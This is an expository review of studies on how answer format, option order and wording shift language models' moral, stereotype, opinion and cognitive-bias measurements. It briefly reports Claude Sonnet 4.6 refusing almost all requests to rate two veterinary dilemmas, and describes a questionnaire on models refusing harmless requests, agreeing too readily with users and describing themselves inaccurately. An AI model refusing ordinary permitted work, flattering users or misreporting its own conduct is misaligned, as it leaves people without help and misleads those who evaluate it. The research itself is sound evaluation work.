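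The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why testing only one answer order is not enough. With "yes" first, its bias was −0.74, made up of −0.40 for the word and −0.33 for the position (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). With "no" first, the two would nearly have cancelled, leaving about −0.07, so a researcher who used only "Answer no or yes" would have missed two large biases.

Sonnet 4.5's figures are less certain than they look because some of its replies did not begin with a clear yes or no, and only 43 per cent of the planned sets of four matching answers were complete.

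### A preference that balanced questions miss

Even after this correction, a pull towards "no" could mean that the model favours the word or that it favours rejecting what the question describes. To separate these, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no". But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld.

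Huang's prompts therefore came in eight versions, which varied whether the question said approve or oppose, whether A or B meant yes, and which letter was printed first. Each letter means "yes" in half the versions and comes first in half, so a preference for a letter or a position cancels out in the average. Any remaining difference between the approve and oppose wordings is what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict (or the negative one) whatever the question is. The formula for $b$ is unchanged, but $p_+$ is now the endorsement when the affirmative verdict supports the cost–benefit course.

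For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, verdict attachment was close to zero (0.04 and 0.03). Their large biases came from a word and a place in the prompt, not from a tendency to reject proposals. With reasoning set to none, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias indistinguishable from zero on the ordinary yes-or-no questions (−0.08) and a word pull of −0.03, but its verdict attachment was 0.42, the largest in the study.

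A value of 0.42 means that a model with no leaning either way on a dilemma ($z$ = 0) would give the affirmative verdict in 71 per cent of runs, whether asked "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?", since 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. An ordinary check, which reverses the question and perhaps the printed order, would rank Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict didn't show up in the yes-or-no questions. Those questions measure a preference for a verdict together with any preference for the word "yes" or "no", so a preference for the word "no" could have hidden it. The preference for the affirmative verdict may also arise only when a model has to translate its verdict into an assigned label.

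Luna's preference did not depend on the letters A and B. It appeared at each of three reasoning settings with all five kinds of label that Huang tested in full, including numbers and plus and minus signs. Its size ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. The wording of the question mattered much more. The 0.42 comes from prompts that differ in a single word, "approve" or "oppose". When Huang instead asked about each course of action in a separate question, as Cheung and colleagues had, Luna's verdict attachment shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with approve-or-oppose tests than of a general tendency in Luna to say yes.

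Other models had different mixtures of biases. Both Google models favoured the first option on yes-or-no questions, while the Claude models with a sizeable position bias favoured the last. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured the word "yes", so not all newer models share the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in most of the models they tested. All 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias, and 20 still did after correcting for the large number of comparisons and ignoring effects smaller than 0.05.

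### What more reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases. The bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions shrank by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. But at its highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost lost its preference for the last option (from −0.13 to −0.02) while keeping its preference for a particular word.

In Luna, the overall bias barely changed as reasoning effort rose from none to low to high (−0.08, −0.07, −0.09). But verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22, while a preference for a position grew. A researcher who measured only the overall bias would have reported that reasoning made no difference. In GPT-5.4 mini, the overall bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19, then fell to 0.11, so a study with only two reasoning settings could have concluded that reasoning causes the bias.

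Prompts and settings also don't reliably control whether a model reasons. Ariel and colleagues found that many models wrote out their working when told not to, while Huang found that models allowed to reason often didn't. At the "low" setting, Sonnet 4.6 generated no reasoning tokens on 96.5 per cent of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1 per cent and Luna on 60.5 per cent. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, half of its replies used seven or fewer. A study that labelled such answers "with reasoning" would mostly be reporting answers produced with little or no reasoning.

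### Easy dilemmas can hide a bias

A small bias score can mean that the format has little influence on a model's answers, or that the dilemmas were easy for it, since few wordings would get a model to approve of something it strongly condemns. To tell these apart, Huang needed a measure of each model's view that did not depend on a yes-or-no answer.

The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, in 24 versions that also varied the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". The stance θ is the average rating of the cost–benefit course minus the average rating of the rule course, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. Huang also measured how the format affected the ratings. For a typical configuration, the stance varied by about 0.14 from one version to another, while the bias on yes-or-no questions reached 0.9. About 90 per cent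 of the variation in stance came from differences between the versions and 10 per cent from repeating the same prompt.

Huang then fitted a simple model of how a stance becomes a yes or no:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $m$ is how far the format shifts the model's effective stance, and $s$ is how gradually its answers change as the stance changes. When $s$ is small, the answers jump from almost always against to almost always for within a narrow range. Suppose $m$ is −0.2, a pull towards "no", and $s$ is 0.1:

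| Stance θ | Endorsement when it requires "yes" | Endorsement when it requires "no" | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| 0.3 (leaning) | 0.73 | 0.99 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 (settled) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The format has the same influence in every row, but a researcher who used only settled dilemmas would not see it. The difference that Lee and colleagues found between contested and uncontested scenarios fits this pattern.

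Three configurations had small scores on yes-or-no questions, for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its estimated $m$ for the word was only −0.03, so the word had little effect on it. It did show a verdict attachment of 0.22 in the test with letters. Gemini 3 Flash was near undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that it was pulled towards both "no" and the first option, which its small score doesn't show. Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting switched so sharply between answers ($s$ = 0.03) that 18 dilemmas are too few to tell how susceptible it is.

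The fit assumes that the format shifts the stance by the same amount in both directions and that the ratings measure the stance accurately. It can support diagnoses like these three, but the exact values of $m$ are less reliable. For Sonnet 4.5, Huang relies only on the direction of the estimated shift.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

In the last method, the model had to read the story and state in its own words the single course of action it would take, without using yes, no or a letter. A second language model then judged whether the answer chose the cost–benefit course, chose the rule course or did not clearly choose either. Huang used judges from two model families to check one against the other.

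Models seldom avoided the question here, whereas GPT-4o did so in a quarter of its replies about the lever. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 answers from 21 configurations. The instruction to name a single course of action probably helped.

The two judges agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge recorded a clear choice of the cost–benefit or the rule course and the other recorded no clear choice. Swapping the order of the options given to the judges, or giving those options neutral labels, never reversed a clear choice. This task is much easier than judging long explanations, because the judge only has to recognise which of two actions someone said they would take.

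Huang also correlated the free-text choices with the ratings across dilemmas within each configuration. The median correlation was 0.87, as was the median correlation between the free-text choices and the stance $z$ from the paired questions. These high correlations show that the methods rank the dilemmas in nearly the same order, but they would not reveal a constant shift, such as a model favouring the rule course slightly more in free text than in ratings on every dilemma.

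Agreement between methods also helps to check whether a surprising result is an error. Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the cost–benefit course in several dilemmas where the other models rejected it. On one about Rwanda, its stance was 0.99, while the leading models averaged −0.67. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it chose the same course in free text. A misread scale could not have produced that pattern, so the models probably differ in moral judgment.

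Asking for free text removes the influence of the answer word but not omission bias. If the friend is about to put the deer down, a model's answer "I would let him go ahead" could reflect either a preference for ending the suffering or a bias against intervening. Only a second story, in which the friend will leave the deer alive unless the model intervenes, can distinguish the two.

### Neither approving nor opposing

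Huang's scores for yes-or-no questions treat "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, but a person who is undecided can truthfully answer "no" to both. If Sonnet 4.5 is undecided about most of the dilemmas, its tendency to answer "no" might be an honest report rather than a bias.

Huang gives several reasons to doubt this. Models almost always chose a course of action when they answered in free text, so they were not unwilling to choose. The pull towards "no" largely disappeared when letters or symbols replaced the words, but an undecided model should have answered B, where B stood for "no", to both questions as readily as it answered "no". GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on nearly as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5 (17 against 18) but showed almost no pull towards either word.

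The objection still has some force when we compare studies. Lee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 what it would do, and it answered "no" to both versions of only 18 per cent of their scenarios. When the questions used "approve" and "oppose", its bias was −0.91, meaning that it said "no" to both nearly every time. The scenarios and instructions also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but it would be a mistake to treat −0.91 as a fixed property of the model.

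There is also less evidence than the 1.35 million calls suggest. The calls make the estimate for each dilemma precise, but they cover only 18 dilemmas, all well known, which the models may have seen in training. Huang never changed the text of the stories. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios made the models' ratings less similar to people's. A model that gives the same answers across formats can still answer differently when a detail of the story changes.

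A model can also change while its name stays the same. Partway through the study, Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to rate the two vet dilemmas. With reasoning off or set to low, it refused at least 471 of 480 requests. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it refused none, though it used few of them.

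## Stereotype and opinion questions in several answer formats

Stereotypes and opinions are not cognitive biases in the strict sense. Opinion questions have no right answer, and a stereotype is a belief about a group, not a faulty way of weighing evidence. Experiments on them are relevant here because several vary only the answer format for the same question, which studies of the classic vignettes have rarely done.

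### The same question asked three ways

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, took 360 questions about gender stereotypes from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, and gave them to three small chat models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In one question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model must say who is bad at maths. Half of the passages contain the answer, for example by adding that the girl found the class too easy and the boy was afraid of failing. The others don't, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

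In the closed format, the model picked "The boy", "The girl" or "Undetermined", and the researchers tested all six orders of the options. In the scaled format, it rated its agreement, on scales of 2 to 10 points, with "The boy is bad at math" and, in a separate prompt, with the same statement about the girl. In the open format, the model answered in its own words, and a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, matched each answer to one of the three options. Every model answered every version ten times.

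A model's answers could contradict each other across formats. When the boy in the passage was afraid of failing, Gemma picked "Undetermined" from the list, strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths, and wrote "The boy" in its free response. Llama picked the girl from the list but wrote "Neither of them."

### Turning the answers into one score

The bias score depends on the number of stereotyped answers (S), answers that go against the stereotype (C) and "undetermined" answers (U). If the passage contains the answer, the score leaves out U. If it doesn't, the score also takes into account how often the model wrongly named someone. The two formulas simplify to

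$$s_{\text{answer given}} = \frac{S - C}{S + C}, \qquad s_{\text{no answer given}} = \frac{S - C}{S + C + U}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions whose passages don't contain enough information to answer them, and it gives 60 "undetermined", 30 stereotyped and 10 counter-stereotyped answers. Its score is 20 per cent. If it instead gives 92 "undetermined", 6 stereotyped and 2 counter-stereotyped answers, its score is 4 per cent, although in both cases three quarters of the answers other than "undetermined" are stereotyped.

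An agreement scale has no "undetermined" option, so Merzlyakova and colleagues counted the midpoint as "undetermined" on scales with an odd number of points, and the central options on scales with an even number. They converted the other ratings to numbers from −1 to 1, so that agreeing that the girl is bad at maths counts towards the stereotype and agreeing that the boy is bad at maths counts against it. They left two-point scales out of the comparison with longer scales because two-point scales have no middle.

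The table gives the scores for passages without the answer, with the share of "undetermined" answers in brackets.

| Model | Listed options | Agreement scales | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4% (63.5%) | 2.8% (21.8%) | 1.4% (97.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (50.1%) | 2.5% (42.5%) | 7.9% (80.8%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8% (79.0%) | −0.1% (39.4%) | 9.2% (66.3%) |

With listed options, Mistral was the most biased of the three models and Gemma the least, but with open answers the ranking reversed. When the passage contained the answer, Mistral and Llama had bias scores of 8.3 and 6.6 per cent with listed options, but all three models scored within one point of zero with open answers.

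### Why open answers looked less biased

Mistral's score fell with open answers because it almost stopped naming anyone. Dividing each score by the share of answers that named someone shows how strongly those answers leaned towards the stereotype. Mistral's lean was about 45 per cent with listed options and 56 per cent with open answers, though the second figure rests on only about 90 answers. Llama's lean rose from 31 to 41 per cent, so neither model became less stereotyped when it named someone. Gemma was the exception. It named someone more often with open answers, but its lean fell from 51 to 27 per cent.

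Abstaining is correct when the passage doesn't contain the answer, so Mistral's low bias score on those questions is justified. But judging from the published totals, it also abstained on more than a quarter of the open questions whose passages did contain the answer, compared with about 8 per cent for Gemma. Mistral had become more cautious in general rather than better at telling which questions it could answer. Qwen also sometimes classified a substantive answer as "undetermined", which would lower the measured bias a little further.

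The wording of a prompt and the order of its answer options also affect how often a model abstains. On questions where "undetermined" was the correct answer, Mistral was right 83 per cent of the time when the options were listed as "undetermined", male, female, and 52 per cent when they were listed as female, "undetermined", male. On questions that used labels such as "man" and "woman" instead of names, its bias score ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 per cent depending only on the order of the options. Telling Gemma to explain its reasoning raised the share of its open answers that were "undetermined" from 55 to 78 per cent.

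*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) also used BBQ and likewise found that models with fewer biased answers often abstained more. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned BBQ questions into stories for a model to continue. Merzlyakova and colleagues cite it as evidence that bias scores from multiple-choice answers and free text correlate only weakly.

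### Whether the scores are comparable

The scaled scores are the hardest to compare with the others. Gemma's average was almost zero, but 24 per cent of its ratings leaned strongly towards the stereotype. Equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled them out. Merzlyakova and colleagues conclude that the average hides stereotyping.

They partly acknowledge a more innocent explanation. A model that knows the passage doesn't contain the answer may strongly disagree with both statements. Strong disagreement scores −1 for the statement that the girl is bad at maths and +1 for the statement that the boy is. The average is zero, but half of the ratings count as strongly stereotyped, even though the model has only declined to say that either child is bad at maths. Comparing the two ratings for each question would separate these cases, since a model that follows the stereotype should agree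 with one statement and disagree with the other.

With a list, a model also cannot pick both the boy and the girl, whereas separate statements let it accept or reject both. The three formats therefore measure somewhat different things, and the differences between their scores are not purely measurement error. For someone choosing a model, the most relevant score comes from the format in which people will use it. A chatbot mostly writes free text, while a program that sorts job applications may pick from a list.

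The evidence comes from only three small models, tested in English on questions that treat gender as male or female. It shows that the answer format can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens with large models.

### Opinions compared with the public's

Merzlyakova and colleagues also used 158 questions on gender from Pew Research Center surveys, with known answers from the American public. They measured the distance between a model's distribution of answers and the public's, from 0 (identical) to 1. Half of the measure depends on how far apart the answers lie on an ordered scale, and the other half ignores their order.

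With listed options, Mistral was closest to the public (a distance of 0.31) and Gemma was furthest (0.37). On agreement scales, Gemma was closest (0.16) and Mistral furthest (0.23). Open answers were further from the public's than answers in either of these formats, at 0.37 to 0.41, although the paper's text places them between the two. Refusals explain little of this gap, because at most about 6 per cent of the open answers were refusals or failed to match an option.

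Part of the scales' advantage probably comes from how the researchers converted ratings into a distribution. They averaged a model's agreement with each option and rescaled the averages to add up to 1. If a model always picks the first of four options from a list, its distribution is 100, 0, 0 and 0 per cent. If it rates its agreement with the same options at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the distribution is about 38, 25, 21 and 17 per cent. The public's answers are also spread out, so the second distribution will usually be closer to them, even if the ratings contain no more information about public opinion than the choices do.

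In an earlier study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found a related problem with listed options. They gave questions from a US census survey to 43 models, and the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. For example, the models tended to choose the option labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order to remove this effect, the answers became almost evenly spread over the options. A model therefore seemed to best represent whichever group of people had the most evenly spread answers.

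### Judging people one at a time or side by side

A closed question can ask about one person or make the model choose between two. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, converted several bias benchmarks, including BBQ, to ask each question both ways. In a simplified example, they could ask "Should the school hire Mary?" and separately ask the same about James, or they could ask "Who should be hired?" and list both names. The bias score is the difference between how often a model favours one group and how often it favours the other.

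Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the differences in their ten main models were mostly small when they asked separate questions and much larger when they asked for a direct choice. On a benchmark that asks who is more likely to have made a toxic remark, nine of the ten models chose the man so often that the difference was at least 0.85. The researchers conclude that separate questions give an illusion of fairness.

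Direct choices can also exaggerate a preference, as they did in the café version of the Linda problem. A model that would hire either candidate scores zero for preference when asked about each one separately. In a direct choice, it scores zero only if it picks at random with equal odds, and models are bad at this. On one benchmark, when Qwen3.5 27B's replies mentioned choosing at random, it still favoured the same side in 81 per cent of cases after the researchers swapped the order. Random choice would do so in 50 per cent.

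The differences in direct choices were also much smaller when the models had to answer immediately than when they reasoned step by step. They did not disappear when models could also answer "Prefer not to answer", an option the models used 80 to nearly 100 per cent of the time on BBQ. Marcuzzi and colleagues' figures show that the difference in the remaining BBQ answers shrank in nine of the ten models, from 34 to 5 points in Qwen3.6 35B, although they say that the option barely changed these preferences. On a benchmark built from Reddit comments, several models' preferences became stronger. The abstention rate therefore does not reliably indicate how biased the other answers are.

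### Do survey wording effects carry over to models?

Survey researchers know many changes to a question that shift people's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five of them on nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* For example, they turned a choice in a Pew question into "Wouldn't you agree that…?", reversed the options or added "Don't know". They also made three kinds of change that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors, and sampled 50 answers to each version.

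Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine language models for five response biases known from human surveys, and no model shifted in the human direction on all five. The "agree" wording significantly increased agreement in six of the nine models, as it does in people. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, the increase was 5.5 percentage points, while moving letters around inside words changed the same answers by 29 points in the opposite direction. A shift in the human direction is weak evidence of a human-like bias if meaningless changes have larger effects. The study also took the human pattern from earlier research and did not give people the same questions.

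The study excluded GPT-4 because it often didn't choose an option. On average, it gave a valid answer in 21 of 50 attempts per question, and for nearly a quarter of the questions it never gave one. Many of its replies began with "As a language model". A forced-choice study may therefore exclude the models that abstain most.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, suspected that the phrase "wouldn't you agree" had blurred earlier results, because "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous. Braun gave five newer models 3,394 English questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition. The neutral version of each question offered two labels, and other versions asked either whether the model agreed or whether it disagreed that the first label was right. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement,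 and found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

The English figures don't show a preference for "no". In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times. It accepted that label 1,417 times by saying "yes" to the "agree" version and 1,476 times by saying "no" to the "disagree" version. A preference for "no" would have lowered the "agree" count and raised the "disagree" count, but both were below the neutral count by about the same amount. Braun compared the "no" answers to the "disagree" version with the number of times a model had chosen the second label, although "no" there means the first. The other four models also accepted the first label less often than in the neutral version, and much less often when accepting it required "no", so if anything they leaned towards "yes". One possible cause of these drops is that the neutral version always printed that label first,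 which would favour it in a model that prefers the first option.

The direction of the preference probably varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings towards "yes" in some current models and towards "no" in others, including models that generate reasoning tokens. Huang's experiments on moral dilemmas separated the effects of the word, its position and the verdict, and also found that their mix differed between models.

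Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) extended the work of Tjuatja and colleagues in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*. They ran 167,400 simulated interviews using 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. All nine models they tested were more likely to choose an answer when it came last than when it came first, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than twenty times as often. The larger models shifted towards a middle option when one was added, but removing "Don't know" had no consistent effect.

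Larger models were generally more stable but still sensitive to paraphrases. The preference for the last option contrasts with the preference for "A" in the census study, so a researcher can't correct for order effects by assuming that models favor a particular position. Showing the options in every order, as Merzlyakova and colleagues did, is safer.

### A rating and a yes-or-no answer

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes-or-no answers with ratings. Five models, including GPT-4o, answered as imaginary survey respondents and judged 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5 per cent of their ratings expressed support, but only 60.7 per cent of their yes-or-no answers did. Support was also lower than in the ratings when the digits 1 and 0 replaced "yes" and "no", at 65.7 per cent when 1 meant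 support and 58.7 per cent when 0 did, so a preference for a particular word does not fully explain the difference.

These figures depend on which ratings count as support. Lu and colleagues counted any rating above the midpoint, including 6 out of 10. A model that uses 6 for merely acceptable statements and answers "yes" only from 7 upwards is consistent, so a higher cut-off might remove much of the gap. But people in a Honduran survey cited by the researchers showed the opposite pattern, answering "yes" more often in the two-option format than their ratings implied.

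In a second experiment the models judged 213 news headlines. Their ratings put 39.9 per cent on the positive side, but with the neutral labels K and L they called only 24.6 per cent positive. The share judged positive was 23.2 per cent when the question was "Is this headline positive?" and 59.3 per cent when it was "Is this headline negative?" and "no" counted as positive. The two shares differed because the models clearly tended to answer "no", often to both questions.

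### Short choices and long answers

Many people use chatbots for advice that runs to several paragraphs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether the values behind a model's short choices also appear in its long answers. They gave 1,360 everyday dilemmas to ten models with downloadable parameters (a base and a chat version from each of five families). In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it reflects values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it private reflects values such as independence and privacy.

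For the short answers, the researchers used the actions a model chose to infer how strongly it preferred each of 301 values, with a method designed to rank players in team games. For the long answers, they told the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it cared about most. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments, its position for that answer was 0.2. A lower average position meant a stronger preference.

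The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Preferences from five arguments also agreed poorly with those from 10 or 20, so answer length mattered even when the task stayed the same. The chat versions were somewhat more consistent than the base versions.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Repeated long answers to the same dilemmas did not always produce the same order of values, and two unstable measures can't correlate strongly. The order in which a model lists arguments also may not match its decision. A model might mention privacy first because it is the obvious objection, and then recommend disclosure. The result is stronger evidence that short choices don't predict which arguments come first in a long answer than that models have different values in each format.

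### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

A more direct check is to compare a model's answers about itself with its behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, does this with a questionnaire written for language models. Its items concern habits such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users and adding disclaimers. Earlier comparisons used human personality tests, so a mismatch might only have shown that human traits describe models badly.

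Each of 25 models rated 240 such statements and answered 60 scenario questions, 30 times each. The ratings fell into five reliable groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-text answers to 20 ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the answers on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

The questionnaire scores hardly predicted the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. Noise in the human ratings limited the highest correlation the study could have detected to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. But people and the rating models agreed much better (0.51), so there were real differences to predict. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was higher for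 verbosity, at 0.40, although with only 25 models the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. A model's description of its own verbosity also did not predict how many words it wrote.

The answer format may account for part of the gap. Rating statements and choosing between actions in a scenario produced unrelated rankings of the models, even when the items concerned the same habits. The questionnaire and the free-text answers also differ in format, so the results don't show whether models describe themselves inaccurately or behave differently when they fill in a questionnaire. Twenty requests may also be too few to bring out habits such as excessive caution.

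On responsiveness, the questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings of free-text answers, but only at 0.18 with people's ratings of a sample of the same answers. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap, which was only just significant (p = 0.04) in one of many comparisons. If it is real, it matters for every study that uses a language model to score free text, because a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against the models' ratings would have found it fairly accurate.

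## Multiple-choice benchmarks of many biases

Most of the experiments so far examined one bias, or one kind of question, in detail. To compare many models on many biases, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can give to any model and score automatically. Most of the questions are multiple-choice versions of classic vignettes.

### From one vignette to 30,000 tests

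*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, describes a way to generate a thousand vignettes from one. The researchers ranked the 188 biases in a chart by how often management publications mention them, and kept the top 30 that they could test on a language model. For each bias they wrote two templates, or vignettes with gaps. The treatment template includes the feature that is supposed to trigger the bias, and the control template leaves it out.

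In the control template for anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide how much of a resource to allocate to some purpose. It picks from 11 options, from 0% to 100%. The treatment template is the same except for an extra question, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Templates for other biases use a seven-point scale, for example from "very likely opinion A" to "very likely opinion B".

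GPT-4o then helped to write 200 scenarios, one for each of eight kinds of manager in each of 25 industries. In one, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company is launching a service package on social media. GPT-4o filled the gaps in the templates to suit each scenario, and a program copied the shared text into both versions. Five tests for each combination of the 30 biases and 200 scenarios gave 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

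Twenty models answered the two versions in separate conversations at temperature 0. Each model could reason freely before choosing, and a second prompt then asked it to extract the number of the option it had chosen. Half of the tests listed the options in reverse order.

Each bias therefore has 1,000 tests, but they all come from the same pair of templates. The tests can show that a result holds for hospital managers as well as bank managers, but not that it would hold with a different procedure. The choice of procedure mattered a great deal in the anchoring experiments.

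The templates also differ in what they treat as a bias:

| Bias | Control version | Treatment version | What counts as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Rate a result described by its success rate | Rate the same result described by its failure rate | A lower rating for the failure rate |
| Escalation of commitment | Would you reverse a poor decision that you made? | Would you reverse one that somebody else made? | Less willingness to reverse your own |
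| Planning fallacy | How much time should this project get? | The same, after news that similar projects overran | Raising the estimate too little |
| Risk compensation | How likely are you to take a risky option? | The same, after a new rule has reduced the risk | Becoming more likely to take it |
| Loss aversion | Choose a sure gain or a gamble | The same choice with the positions swapped | Preferring the sure gain both times |

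An unbiased model should give the same rating in both versions of the framing test but change its answer in the planning test. In the loss-aversion test, consistent answers show the bias.

The loss-aversion test offers a choice between a sure gain of $a$ and a gamble with equal chances of winning $\lambda a$ and losing $a$, with λ above 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as better on average, but its average gain is $(\lambda - 1)a/2$, which exceeds $a$ only if λ is above 3. If $a$ is $100 and λ is 2.5, the gamble wins $250 or loses $100, an average gain of $75. A model that takes the sure $100 has chosen the option with the higher average gain but is scored as loss-averse.

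### Turning two answers into a score

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University, reuses 30 items from this benchmark and gives the simplest score:

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

Here $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average option numbers chosen in the control and treatment versions, and $n$ is the number of options. The direction parameter $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the direction of the human bias gives a positive score. Suppose a model's average choice on an 11-point anchoring item is 5.0 without the anchor and 6.5 with a high anchor. With $k$ = 1, the score is 1.5/10 = 0.15, a shift of 15 per cent of the scale. A score of 0 means no shift, and a score of 1 means a move from one end of the scale to the other.

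Malberg and colleagues use a different formula. In its most common form, with $a_C$ and $a_T$ as the two chosen options, it is

$$m = k\,\frac{a_C - a_T}{\max(a_C, a_T)}$$

This formula divides by the larger answer instead of the length of the scale, so the same shift scores higher between low-numbered options. A difference between options 1 and 2 scores 0.50, and a difference between options 10 and 11 scores 0.09. Both would score 0.10 on Kraishan's formula. The two formulas also subtract in opposite orders, which affects how to interpret Kraishan's results.

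### What the averages hide

All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models. The average score across models and biases was 0.13, but this combines positive and negative scores. Framing averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. Status-quo bias averaged −0.42, so the models tended to prefer change. The disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, averaged −0.69, meaning the models mostly sold the losing investments.

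Models can also differ widely on a bias whose average score is near zero. Conservatism, the tendency to revise a belief too little after new evidence, averaged 0.03 across models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.44 and Phi-3.5 scored 0.60.

Positive and negative scores can cancel and make a strongly biased model look neutral, so Malberg and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of the scores. The models averaged 0.36 on this measure, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers single out as the least biased of the capable models, scored 0.31. A program that picked options at random had a signed average of 0.00 but an absolute average of 0.54, worse than every model, because two random picks usually differ. The absolute measure therefore counts erratic answers as bias.

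The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the lowest average on both measures, at 0.03 and 0.30. It also failed to pick an option in 33 per cent of the tests.

### Three definitions of a biased answer

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, define bias by a single answer, whereas the Munich benchmark defines it as a relation between two. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 templates for eight biases, and a program filled each template in 25 different ways from lists of words and ranges of numbers. They wrote every prompt at five levels of detail and collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The models replied in free text, and a program matched each reply to one of the listed answers by looking for similar wording and for positive or negative words nearby. Each answer counted as biased, unbiased or unrelated.

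The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the very small Qwen2.5 0.5B. The range for a single bias can be much wider. On framing, o4-mini gave the biased answer 6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 1.5B 87 per cent. Unrelated answers count towards the total, so a model that often gives them will look less biased.

The test has no control version, so its results depend on which answers the researchers label as biased. Some of the labels are easy to defend. In one of the paper's examples, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89 per cent of the time, so choosing the second is a mistake.

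Other labels are harder to defend. In one question, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and one wears overalls while the other wears a dress shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as bias to say that the person in the shirt is the therapist, because they treat both possibilities as equally likely. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. Suppose half of electricians and 2 per cent of therapists wear overalls, while half of therapists and 10 per cent of electricians wear dress shirts. The person in the shirt is then 125 times as likely to be the therapist as the electrician (0.5 × 0.5 against 0.02 × 0.1). Knipper and colleagues also marked Gemma 2 9B as biased for answering that a man with tattoos and a baggy designer shirt was more likely to be a photographer than a man in formal clothes. On this kind of question, models gave the supposedly biased answer slightly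 more than half the time.

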